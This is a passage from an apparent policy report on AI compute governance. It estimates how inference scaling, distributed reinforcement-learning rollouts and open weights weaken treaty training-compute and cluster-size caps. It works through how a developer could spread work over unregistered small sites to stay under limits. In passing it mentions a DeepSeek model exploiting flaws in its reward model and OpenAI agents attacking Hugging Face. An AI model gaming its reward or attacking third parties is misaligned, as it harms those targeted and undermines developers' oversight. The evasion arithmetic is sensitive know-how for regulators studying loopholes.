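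### The arithmetic of many attempts

Inference-time scaling has three common forms. A model can reason for longer before it answers, a program can pick one of the model's many separate attempts, or a group of agents can divide a task. An agent here is a model that uses tools and works through many steps.

Many separate attempts, or best-of-n, has the simplest arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

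1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, even 1,000 attempts give only a 63% chance.

An imperfect checker puts a ceiling on this. Suppose it passes every correct answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. Among answers that pass, the correct share is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a model is correct on 5% of attempts (p) and the checker passes 5% of wrong answers (f), every 100 attempts produce on average 5 correct answers and 4.75 wrong ones that pass. The developer can't tell them apart, so accuracy can't exceed about 51%. A stronger model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt therefore remains more accurate, however many attempts the weaker model makes.

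Correlated errors have a similar effect. Attempts by one model share its gaps in knowledge, so a failure makes the next failure more likely. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) therefore treats the formula for independent attempts as an upper bound. How far results fall below it depends on the hardest tasks, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that average success and correlation between attempts aren't enough to determine the shortfall. Two models can match on both measures even though only one would eventually solve every task.

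The table shows this for a model with a 5% average success rate. In both middle columns, attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.05. Difficulty varies smoothly across tasks in one column, while in the other the model succeeds on 10% of attempts at half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Attempts | Independent, perfect checker | Smoothly varying difficulty, perfect checker | Half the tasks out of reach, perfect checker | Independent, checker passes 5% of wrong answers |
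|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 51% |

The last three columns are almost identical at ten attempts, so a developer who tested a model with that many couldn't tell whether another 990 would be worth paying for.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the checker problem on short programming exercises. They generated at least 200 programs for each exercise, kept those that passed the standard tests, and ran these through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several would have been less accurate than GPT-4o with one attempt. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often five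 or fewer, even if compute was free, because an exercise that needs many attempts is usually hard and its first passing answer is more likely to be wrong. The models are from 2024 and people wrote the tests, so the exact numbers are dated, but accuracy under this method is still limited by the share of passing programs that are correct.

Proof checkers are the main exception. A program such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof, so any proof it accepts is correct and f is essentially zero. For ordinary written proofs, developers can also use inference to check the work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one part of the system proposes errors in a proof and another takes 16 votes on whether each is real. Searching smaller pieces of the proof can find more errors, but extra votes add little once there are enough to establish which verdict the model gives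 most often.

Without a way to check answers, a developer can sample many attempts and take the most common answer. If 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, sampling more attempts makes the wrong answer almost certain to win. Stroebl and colleagues cite evidence that majority voting makes results worse on hard tasks.

### Parallel attempts and long reasoning

Parallel attempts suit tasks where checking an answer is much easier and more reliable than finding one, such as formal proofs and programs with thorough tests. Long reasoning suits tasks where each step depends on the one before. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 77% on GPQA-Diamond and 95% on the hardest level of a maths test, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI believes that o1 was built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, though OpenAI hasn't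 confirmed this.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute. Both usually scored higher when they reasoned for longer, but the benefit depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in reasoning length. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service with tools, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model benefited more on harder tests. A small model with a large inference budget therefore seems weakest on the tasks that would most worry a regulator.

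More reasoning also stops helping at some point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores flattened across models and tests as reasoning got longer, and that in most half-year periods the model that used the most tokens didn't get the highest score. The length at which reasoning stops helping has been growing, though, so a plateau measured in one year doesn't reliably predict the next year's.

Groups of agents combine both approaches. A coordinating agent splits a job, others work on the parts in parallel, and they exchange text. A thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second each produce 1.6 Mbit/s. If every agent read everything the others wrote, it would have to process 50,000 tokens a second, so the compute needed for reading limits such groups long before their network links do. They gain most on jobs with largely independent parts.

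Parallel attempts and long reasoning are both loosely coupled across sites, but long reasoning takes more time. At 50 tokens a second, a 10,000-token answer takes 200 seconds, and so do a hundred parallel attempts if enough accelerators are free. A single chain of reasoning 100 times longer takes about five and a half hours, and extra sites don't shorten it.

### Turning expensive answers into training data

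A developer can use inference-time scaling to make synthetic data. Suppose a model solves certain problems 5% of the time. The developer runs 45 attempts at each problem, keeps the answers that pass a reliable checker, and trains a new model on them. If the new model succeeds 30% of the time, it needs seven attempts instead of 45 for a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, and the developer can repeat the process on harder problems.

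*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero to show how much a model can improve by training on the results of its own search. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. It searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, then trained its network to predict the result of that search without searching. Within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, compared with about 3,000 for the best human players. The final network still scored 3,055 without any search, so training had moved skill from the search into the weights.

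Go has a perfect checker, because the rules decide who won. With an imperfect checker, the training data contains wrong answers, and a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Ord knew of no laboratory that had made the loop work for language models by October 2025, and thinks its gains might plateau quickly or be limited to areas such as maths and programming.

The evidence for a single round is much stronger. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites training smaller models on a frontier model's reasoning as one reason that a given capability gets cheaper. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 and its GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The cost fell about threefold, and Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold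 a year. Ruiloba Portilla estimates a median 73-fold annual fall in the cost of running a broad set of tests, but an alternative weighting gives 27-fold, or 32,000-fold if one outlying group is included. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the lower estimates are safer.

The training step for one round can need little compute. Training a student with 32 billion weights for one pass over four million answers of 5,000 tokens each takes about 3.8×10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would finish this in under three days at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume. A developer could generate the data at many unregistered sites and train the student at one more without crossing any of the treaty's FLOP limits, unless the treaty also counted the teacher's earlier training.

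### Ord's argument that inference scaling reshapes governance

Ord is a researcher at Oxford University. His case begins with the claim that extra inference can substitute for extra training. Increasing inference tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training three- to tenfold. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first version of his essay, turns this into a rule of thumb:

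effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference is equivalent to one trained with close to 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Laws that regulate models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP of training would not cover it. Ord adds that companies can spread inference over many locations, so governments would learn less from watching the largest data centres.

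Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raised this concern before the essay did, noting in 2024 that o1-preview and o1-mini would probably have escaped SB 1047, a vetoed California bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the main training thresholds imposes any duty on inference, and concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

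Ruiloba Portilla's data contradict the strong version of that conclusion. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, so the best results need both training compute and inference. Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times more inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to compensate. This estimate is rough, since in the example behind it, models needed 1.6 million and 111,000 tokens to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a ratio of only 14.

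Ord and Ruiloba Portilla agree on the exchange rate, since 1 divided by 1.4 is 0.71, but disagree about how far a developer can go before the plateau. Ord acknowledges plateaus but expects companies to keep raising them, and points to OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini. Ruiloba Portilla sees an upper limit on gains for any given amount of training. However, that analysis covers single runs, not repeated attempts with a filter, so it provides little evidence about tasks with a near-perfect checker, where Ord's case is strongest.

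Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models now use far more compute per task partly because they complete larger tasks. Writing a whole program takes more tokens than writing one function, however capable the model is. Rising token use is therefore weak evidence that developers are using extra inference compute to make models more capable.

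Epoch AI's evidence on falling costs responded to another of Ord's claims, that heavy inference would be a lasting economic burden. Falling costs would weaken a cluster-size limit. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a task that costs 100 times the normal price today would cost one to four times today's normal price in two years. A small site could then do work that now takes a large one.

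Defenders of thresholds can answer that they never meant them to measure capability exactly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using training compute to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. Ord moved closer to this position during 2025. In February he wrote that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training thresholds. In October he wrote that it could undermine them, but that regulators shouldn't necessarily abandon them, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of compute. He suggests testing models with large inference budgets, or setting a lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them to use such budgets. In the February version, he rejected adding inference to the threshold itself, because the rule would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model.

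### A small model with 100 times the compute

By the rule of thumb, 100 times more inference improves performance about as much as 25 times more training compute. With that much inference, a model trained with just under 10^22 FLOP, below every threshold in the treaty and in US and EU rules, would perform like one trained with 2.5×10^23 FLOP. That is a quarter of the level at which the treaty bans training. To match a model at the ban's limit, the developer would need about 700 times the usual inference. Matching one at 10^26 FLOP would take about 500,000 times the usual inference, which is probably far beyond the point where gains level off for most tasks.

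The result is less reassuring for models trained with more compute. A model just under the treaty's ban, at 10^24 FLOP, would perform like one trained with 2.5×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The 10^24 FLOP model would have about 91 billion weights if its developer balanced size and data in the usual way. A 10,000-token answer would take about 1.8×10^15 FLOP, so 100 attempts would take 1.8×10^17, or half an hour on one H100 at a tenth of its peak speed. An unregistered site with 16 H100s could handle about 750 tasks a day at 100 attempts each.

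The cluster-size limit therefore restricts how many tasks the developer can run at this level, but barely affects whether it can run them at all. Ord similarly argues that scaling inference 100-fold cuts the number of copies a company can serve to 1%, which delays wide economic use but has little effect on someone who needs good answers to a few questions, for example about chemical or biological weapons.

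### The same compute on 1,000 small sites

If 16,000 H100s are spread over 1,000 sites of 16, the sites together complete as many tasks using parallel attempts as a single cluster would, 750,000 a day in this example. Each site sends and receives about 0.3 Mbit/s of answers. Separate attempts also avoid the averaging loss that makes pre-training over small sites inefficient.

The sites can also work together on one problem. Ord imagines a developer who uses 100,000 times the normal compute on a few important tasks. With the same model, 100,000 attempts would take a single site about 32 hours and 1,000 sites a few minutes. If the problem needed one long chain of reasoning, 1,000 sites would be no faster than one, and a chain 100,000 times longer would take more than seven months.

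Each site also has to hold the model. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1 fits within the treaty's memory limit of 1,280 GB, but a model with two trillion weights does not. The developer would have to split the larger model between sites, which would add a delay to every token.

Executive Order 14110 would not have required anyone to register these 16,000 H100s even in one building, because their combined computing capacity is only a sixth of its threshold. The treaty does cover them, but inspectors would have to find 1,000 separate rooms. The purchase would be easier to notice, since the H100s cost about $500 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

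## How much of a frontier model's compute can run loosely coupled

How much a cap on cluster size hinders a developer depends on how a model's compute divides between loosely coupled work, such as rollouts and synthetic data generation, and work that loses efficiency over slow links, such as pre-training.

### A formula for the cost of a cap

Let f be the share of a model's total development compute that is loosely coupled, and let k be the factor by which a cap raises the compute cost of the rest. Development compute is everything a developer spends on producing a model, including pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments, but not the inference that later serves customers. If the project would cost 1 without a cap, its cost under the cap is

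cost = (1 − f) × k + f

The formula assumes that the developer can move any accelerator to any task. It also assumes that slow links don't increase the compute needed for loosely coupled work. The second assumption is slightly optimistic, because ECHO-2 needed extra rollout workers to make up for slow broadcasts.

The table uses k = 3, roughly the penalty in Rahman's simulation of a 10^25 FLOP run over 100 Mbit/s links, and k = 10, an illustrative value for a stricter cap or a larger run. The delay is how long a developer's compute would take to grow by the cost factor if it grew fourfold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025).

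| f | Cost at k = 3 | Delay | Cost at k = 10 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10 months | 10.0 | 20 months |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 8 months | 8.2 | 18 months |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 7 months | 6.4 | 16 months |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 3 months | 2.8 | 9 months |

If a share f of the compute can run loosely coupled and the cap multiplies the cost of the rest by k, the extra cost is (1 − f) × (k − 1) times the uncapped cost. Loosely coupled work therefore cuts the extra cost by the share f, or 40% at f = 0.4. It cuts the delay by a smaller share, because compute grows exponentially and the last few multiples of cost add little time. A developer facing a tenfold penalty would need f above 0.89 to keep the total below double the uncapped cost.

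### From reinforcement learning to the whole model

INTELLECT-2's rollout workers supplied about four times as much compute as its learner, which suggests f = 0.8. But that ratio covers only reinforcement learning, because another company had already pre-trained the model. If a developer uses as much compute for pre-training as for reinforcement learning, then of every ten units, five go to pre-training, four to rollouts and one to the learner. Only the rollouts are loosely coupled, so f = 0.4. The cost is then 2.2 times the uncapped cost at k = 3 and 6.4 times at k = 10, compared with 1.4 and 2.8 times for f = 0.8.

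In general,

f = w × R / (P + R)

where P is the compute for pre-training, R is the compute for reinforcement learning, and w is the share of reinforcement learning that goes to rollouts. Synthetic data would raise f further. If the same developer also spent a quarter as much on generating text as on pre-training, as Microsoft did for phi-4, f would be 0.47.

The value of w depends on the unit of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per weight for each token a model writes and six for each token it trains on. If the learner trains on every token, rollouts account for a quarter of the FLOP. If INTELLECT-2's published 4 to 1 ratio of rollouts to training were in FLOP, its workers would have written 12 tokens for every one the learner trained on. The workers wrote answers that the learner never trained on, but probably not that many,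 so the ratio may describe the machines' capacity instead.

Rollouts take a much larger share of the hours than of the arithmetic, because generation uses so little of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity. *CantoneseLLM v2* (September 2026) reports that in the main stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 81% of each step for a model with 8 billion weights and 87% for one with 30 billion. In a short earlier stage, it took 37% for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. The 87% includes time spent waiting for a few answers that ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens, while the average answer was about 3,700 tokens.

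Hours are the better unit for a cap on clusters because the developer has to buy or rent accelerators whether or not they run at full speed. A w of 0.8 is reasonable for long reasoning tasks. It also fits RollArt's largest run, which used five rollout accelerators for every learner accelerator, and INTELLECT-3, which used 44 of 60 machines for rollouts.

### Compute that developers have disclosed

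Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. DeepSeek has since published one of the few detailed breakdowns for a leading reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero (a precursor that learned through reinforcement learning alone), 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data. The R1-Zero run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, and the R1 run used the same number for about 80. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour, excludes preliminary experiments with a smaller model.

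DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800-hours to train V3, the base model for R1, according to a passage of its report quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). R1's reasoning training was therefore 5% of the combined compute for the two models. With w = 0.8, f is 0.04, and a cap with k = 3 would have made the project 2.9 times as expensive.

Before DeepSeek published its costs, Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6×10^23 FLOP and cost $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pre-training V3. The cost DeepSeek reported was less than a third of that, even with R1-Zero included. Estimates for companies that publish less could be just as far off.

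Several model reports from 2026 break down compute by stage, though for much smaller projects. *EngGPT2* (March 2026) lists about 235,000 of its 250,000 GPU-hours for pre-training and only 4,000 for all post-training. Post-training took 1.6% of the hours but only 0.6% of the FLOP, because the accelerators ran at well below 10% of their peak speed then. The whole project used 5.7×10^22 FLOP, about 1/670 of the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

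*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026), by contrast, reports about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pre-training (further pre-training of an existing model), 17,200 of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning. Post-training took a third of these hours, but reinforcement learning took only 1.4%. Fine-tuning needs fast links, so a large post-training share doesn't imply a large f.

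In *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 84% of the compute its developers added. Continued pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training together took the other 327 GPU-hours. However, the developers also started from an existing model, and the total excludes that model's original pre-training.

Starting from an existing model doesn't always remove the tightly coupled work. Thomson, a model for legal work and other professional uses, started from a model that had already been post-trained, but its developers still pre-trained it on another 200 billion tokens (*Thomson*, August 2026).

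These figures also leave out much of the unsuccessful work. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports another 775 GPU-hours for failed attempts at reinforcement learning, almost half as much as the successful runs used. The Indic report excludes tests, discarded runs and experimental branches. Epoch AI thinks such research could use far more compute than the final reasoning run if developers have to try many problem sets and reward models. Many separate experiments can run at separate sites, which would raise f, but only if each one fits within the cap. No developer publishes this compute use in full, so f for total development compute is uncertain even for the best-documented models.

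### What frontier companies have claimed

xAI made the boldest public claim in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) states that the company used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with over ten times more compute than before. The announcement gives no FLOP or hours. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), reads a chart in xAI's launch video as showing equal compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

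Other statements from the launch are harder to reconcile with that reading. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported xAI's claim that Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said Grok 4 used ten times more than any rival model had, and Elon Musk said total training had grown tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If xAI had reused a pre-training run of Grok 3's size and used the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, the total would only have doubled. A tenfold total would require either a much larger pre-training run or about nine times as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. Musk may have meant reinforcement learning alone.

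Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague, and it doesn't estimate the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the split was even and w was 0.8, about 98 million hours could have run on scattered hardware, although xAI ran the reinforcement learning on one cluster. Under a cap with k = 3, the cost would rise to about $1.1 billion, compared with $1.5 billion if all the work needed fast links. At k = 10, the figures would be $3.1 billion and $4.9 billion.

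OpenAI has disclosed plans for a major RL run but not RL's share of a model's compute. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training to strengthen its safeguards. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quoted the company as saying that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that the run had restarted on 28 August. The largest RL run could still be small next to pre-training, so neither statement is enough to calculate f.

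Only rough estimates exist for other leading companies. OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and Epoch AI takes this to mean reinforcement learning compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning was still small at every company, and that they were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. By October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

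The table applies the formula to the published numbers, with w = 0.8 throughout. Epoch AI calculated the two lowest shares from details that Microsoft and Nvidia had released. Both developers first fine-tuned their models on reasoning text generated by another company's model, so that company had already done part of the work.

| Model | Share of compute for reinforcement learning | Status and date | f | Cost at k = 3 | Cost at k = 10 |
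|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Estimated, May 2025 | About 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | Estimated, May 2025 | Under 0.01 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| EngGPT2 | At most 1.6% (all post-training) | Disclosed, March 2026 | About 0.01 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | Disclosed, 2025 | 0.04 | 2.9 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, earlier figure | 17% | Estimated, 2025 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
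| Grok 4 | About 50% | Claimed, July 2025 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| CantoneseLLM v2, added compute only | 84% | Disclosed, September 2026 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The only high value of f for a complete frontier model comes from a company's claim about itself. The disclosed figures point to values below 0.05, but they come from early 2025 or from small projects, and frontier developers have scaled up reinforcement learning since then. A reasonable guess for frontier models in 2026 is 0.1 to 0.4, though the true value could well be lower or higher.

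### Share of compute and share of capability

A small share of a model's training compute can produce much of its ability. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were built on the same pre-trained weights, and R1's reasoning training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3.

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 |
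| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The gains were largest on programming and science problems where step-by-step reasoning helps. Scores for factual knowledge rose much less, and instruction following got slightly worse.

Epoch AI uses results like these to argue that compute totals combining the stages are misleading, because a FLOP of reasoning training has improved capability more than a FLOP of pre-training. Its main example is the step from GPT-4o to o1. It argues that scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same small amount of extra compute for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* likewise attributes o1's gains to a major innovation in training methods.

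In a second example, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI put the compute for this at a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek's own figure is 3.6%, which implies an even higher return per FLOP.

The effect of a cap depends on whether the developer already has a pre-trained model. Repeating the whole R1 project at k = 3 would take 2.9 times the original compute, mostly because of pre-training. A developer who already had V3's weights would pay only for the reasoning training, for which f is about 0.8. The cost would rise from $294,000 to about $412,000 at k = 3, or $823,000 at k = 10. A cap therefore does little to stop a developer from improving a capable pre-trained model's reasoning, and mainly affects who can produce the pre-trained model.

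The returns also depend on that model's quality, as Epoch AI acknowledges. With a good one, a second developer can improve on the first developer's results. Senghaas and colleagues built INTELLECT-3 on a pre-trained model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and report an 8% better programming score than Z.ai got from its own post-training of the same weights.

Ord finds that reinforcement learning noticeably improved o1's performance at a fixed answer length, and that reasoning for about 30 times longer improved it much more. The compute for that longer reasoning isn't part of development compute, so f leaves it out. Ord adds that frontier developers already spend more on deploying models than on training them. Since most deployment consists of handling separate requests, a cap affects a smaller share of a company's total compute than of its development compute.

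### How far reinforcement learning will scale

Ord has made the most detailed argument that the shift towards reinforcement learning is close to its limit. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's published charts of its models' AIME scores. In the first, 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. A chart from o3's launch is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

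Ord combines this with two estimates that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more pre-training, roughly the step between generations of GPT models. He concludes that matching one such step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. One reason he gives is that, by his estimate, a model learning from success or failure on whole tasks gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as one learning to predict every next token.

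Poor returns to reinforcement learning mattered little while it was a tiny share of training costs. In Ord's example, if reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase was possible, after which scaling would no longer be cheap.

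Epoch AI also expected a slowdown, for a different reason. If reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI drew no firm conclusion about returns, but noted that the published curves looked much like those for pre-training. It listed other possible obstacles, including a shortage of suitable problems and uncertainty about how well the training carries over to tasks outside maths and programming.

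DeepSeek had a related problem with a learned reward model, which scores answers for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests, because it had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. More compute may therefore help little where no program can check the answer.

Companies and some analysts are more optimistic. Amodei described the method in January 2025 as early on its scaling curve. xAI had already extended its training data from mostly maths and programming to many more domains, and it announced plans to scale the method further and to move from tasks with checkable answers to complex real-world problems. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis credits the method with recent progress and expects more. The AI companies know their own results but have a commercial interest in promising more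 progress. OpenAI's decision to restart its large run in August 2026 is better evidence, since it committed compute to the method ten months after Ord's forecast, though the company may value even very expensive gains.

Ord's estimates are uncertain too. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, so he had to infer the scale. AIME is also a single maths competition, and returns on long tasks that use tools might be better or worse.

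Ord's pessimism and Epoch AI's point about high returns are compatible. If each tenfold increase in a stage's compute adds a fixed amount of capability, Ord's figures imply that a tenfold increase in pre-training adds three times as much as one in reinforcement learning, because a 100-fold increase in pre-training matches a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. An extra FLOP of reinforcement learning then adds about 33 times as much capability as an extra FLOP of pre-training when reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute, but only a third as much when the two stages use equal compute.

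On these assumptions, a developer with a fixed budget would do best to spend a quarter of it on reinforcement learning. That would give f = 0.2 and a cost of 2.6 at k = 3 or 8.2 at k = 10. The even split that xAI's chart seems to show would be too much reinforcement learning, unless returns on xAI's wider range of tasks were better than Ord's figures imply.

A cap would change the best split between pre-training and reinforcement learning, because it raises the cost of pre-training relative to rollouts. Suppose an even split was ideal for a developer without a cap. At k = 3, pre-training costs three times as much, but reinforcement learning costs only 1.4 times as much because the penalty applies only to the learner. With the same logarithmic returns, the cheapest way to reach the original capability uses 32% less pre-training and 46% more reinforcement learning. The total cost is √(3 × 1.4)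 = 2.05 times the original, slightly below the 2.2 that the formula gives for an unchanged split. At k = 10, it is 5.3 times instead of 6.4. The developer's f would rise from 0.4 to about 0.55 at k = 3, so estimates of f from uncapped training runs probably understate how much work would move to loosely coupled hardware under a cap.

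## What still needs tightly linked chips

A cap on cluster size pushes developers towards loosely coupled work, but some work is hard to spread across separate clusters. Reinforcement learning needs a pre-trained model to start from and a learner whose chips exchange gradients. Rollout workers need enough fast-linked memory to hold the model. Each update builds on the last, so there is a limit to how much extra sites can shorten a run.

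### Getting a base model

All the reinforcement-learning runs on language models described so far started from pre-trained weights. INTELLECT-2 built on QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 built on V3, and Senghaas and colleagues built INTELLECT-3 on GLM-4.5-Air-Base. A developer without such weights has to pre-train a model, and small sites are worst at pre-training. Rahman looked for the cheapest way to match the training compute of well-known models using 100 Mbit/s links and sites under 16 H100-equivalents of speed. Epoch AI estimated the training compute totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

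| Training compute to match | Sites | Hardware cost | Centralised run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| GPT-4, 2.1×10^25 FLOP | 101 | $91 million | 7.8×10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-5, 6.6×10^25 FLOP | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9×10^25 FLOP |

Between the GPT-4 row and the GPT-5 row, the hardware bill rises 25-fold, but the model improves only as much as it would from 2.4 times more compute in a single cluster, because the sites can't hold a model large enough to make good use of the rest. The strongest argument that caps still work is that, if the simulation is right, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents holds new base models to roughly the level of one trained with 2×10^25 FLOP in a single cluster, even for a developer with billions of dollars.

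A developer can avoid the problem by downloading a model. DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, and the largest open model mentioned in *Breaking Routing and Inter-Device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (Zarka, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights. Open models also keep getting better as starting points. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.9% for INTELLECT-2, but Prime Intellect changed the base model, the fine-tuning and the tasks at the same time, so the scores don't show how much the base contributed.

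Downloading an open model instead of pre-training one works less well over time if the cap is global. A national cap leaves foreign developers free to pre-train new open models, but a worldwide cap would stop new ones from appearing. Reinforcement learning could still improve the reasoning of existing models, but it adds little factual knowledge, as the comparison of R1 with V3 showed, and bringing an old model up to date takes more pre-training.

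### A learner that grows with the model

The learner needs far more memory than a rollout worker because, besides the weights, it stores a gradient and the optimiser's running averages, all at high precision. Rahman's simulator fits a model with 91 billion weights on 16 H100s, or about 14 bytes per weight. At that rate, a 32-billion-weight model takes about 450 GB, well under the treaty's limit of 1,280 GB. INTELLECT-3's 106 billion weights would take 1.5 TB, and a trillion weights would take 14 TB, or 11 times the limit.

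Long rollouts also take up memory. For INTELLECT-3, the intermediate results for one sequence of 48,000 tokens took up about 18 GB, and some of the harder tasks needed at least 64,000 tokens. Senghaas and colleagues tried splitting the attention calculation for each sequence between two accelerators. This allowed sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, but it halved the number they could process at once and reduced accuracy. They instead moved the intermediate results into the machines' ordinary memory, which allowed sequences of up to 72,000 tokens and reduced speed by about 0.1%. The treaty counts only accelerator memory, so this method would also help a developer who is trying to stay under its limit.

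The learner can also strain a fast network. INTELLECT-3's optimiser, Muon, needs the complete gradient for each matrix, but each of the learner's accelerators holds only a piece. Gathering the pieces congested the 400 Gbit/s network until the team reorganised how the accelerators exchanged them.

Using DiLoCo for the learner reduces this traffic. Miahi and Belilovsky believe they were the first to show that it works for reinforcement learning on language models, but they tested it only on models with up to 7 billion weights. DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the memory each copy needs, since every copy holds the whole model. To train a trillion-weight model at sites of 16 H100s, a developer would have to split the layers of each copy over at least 11 sites. Rahman conservatively estimates that splitting over eight sites wastes 44% of the compute in pre-training.

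Training a low-rank adapter is more practical. The frozen weights then need only one byte each, so a trillion of them would take 1,000 GB of the 1,280 GB and leave 280 GB for the adapter and intermediate results. That is tight, and none of the runs described so far tried it on a site that small.

### Three ways to split a model for inference

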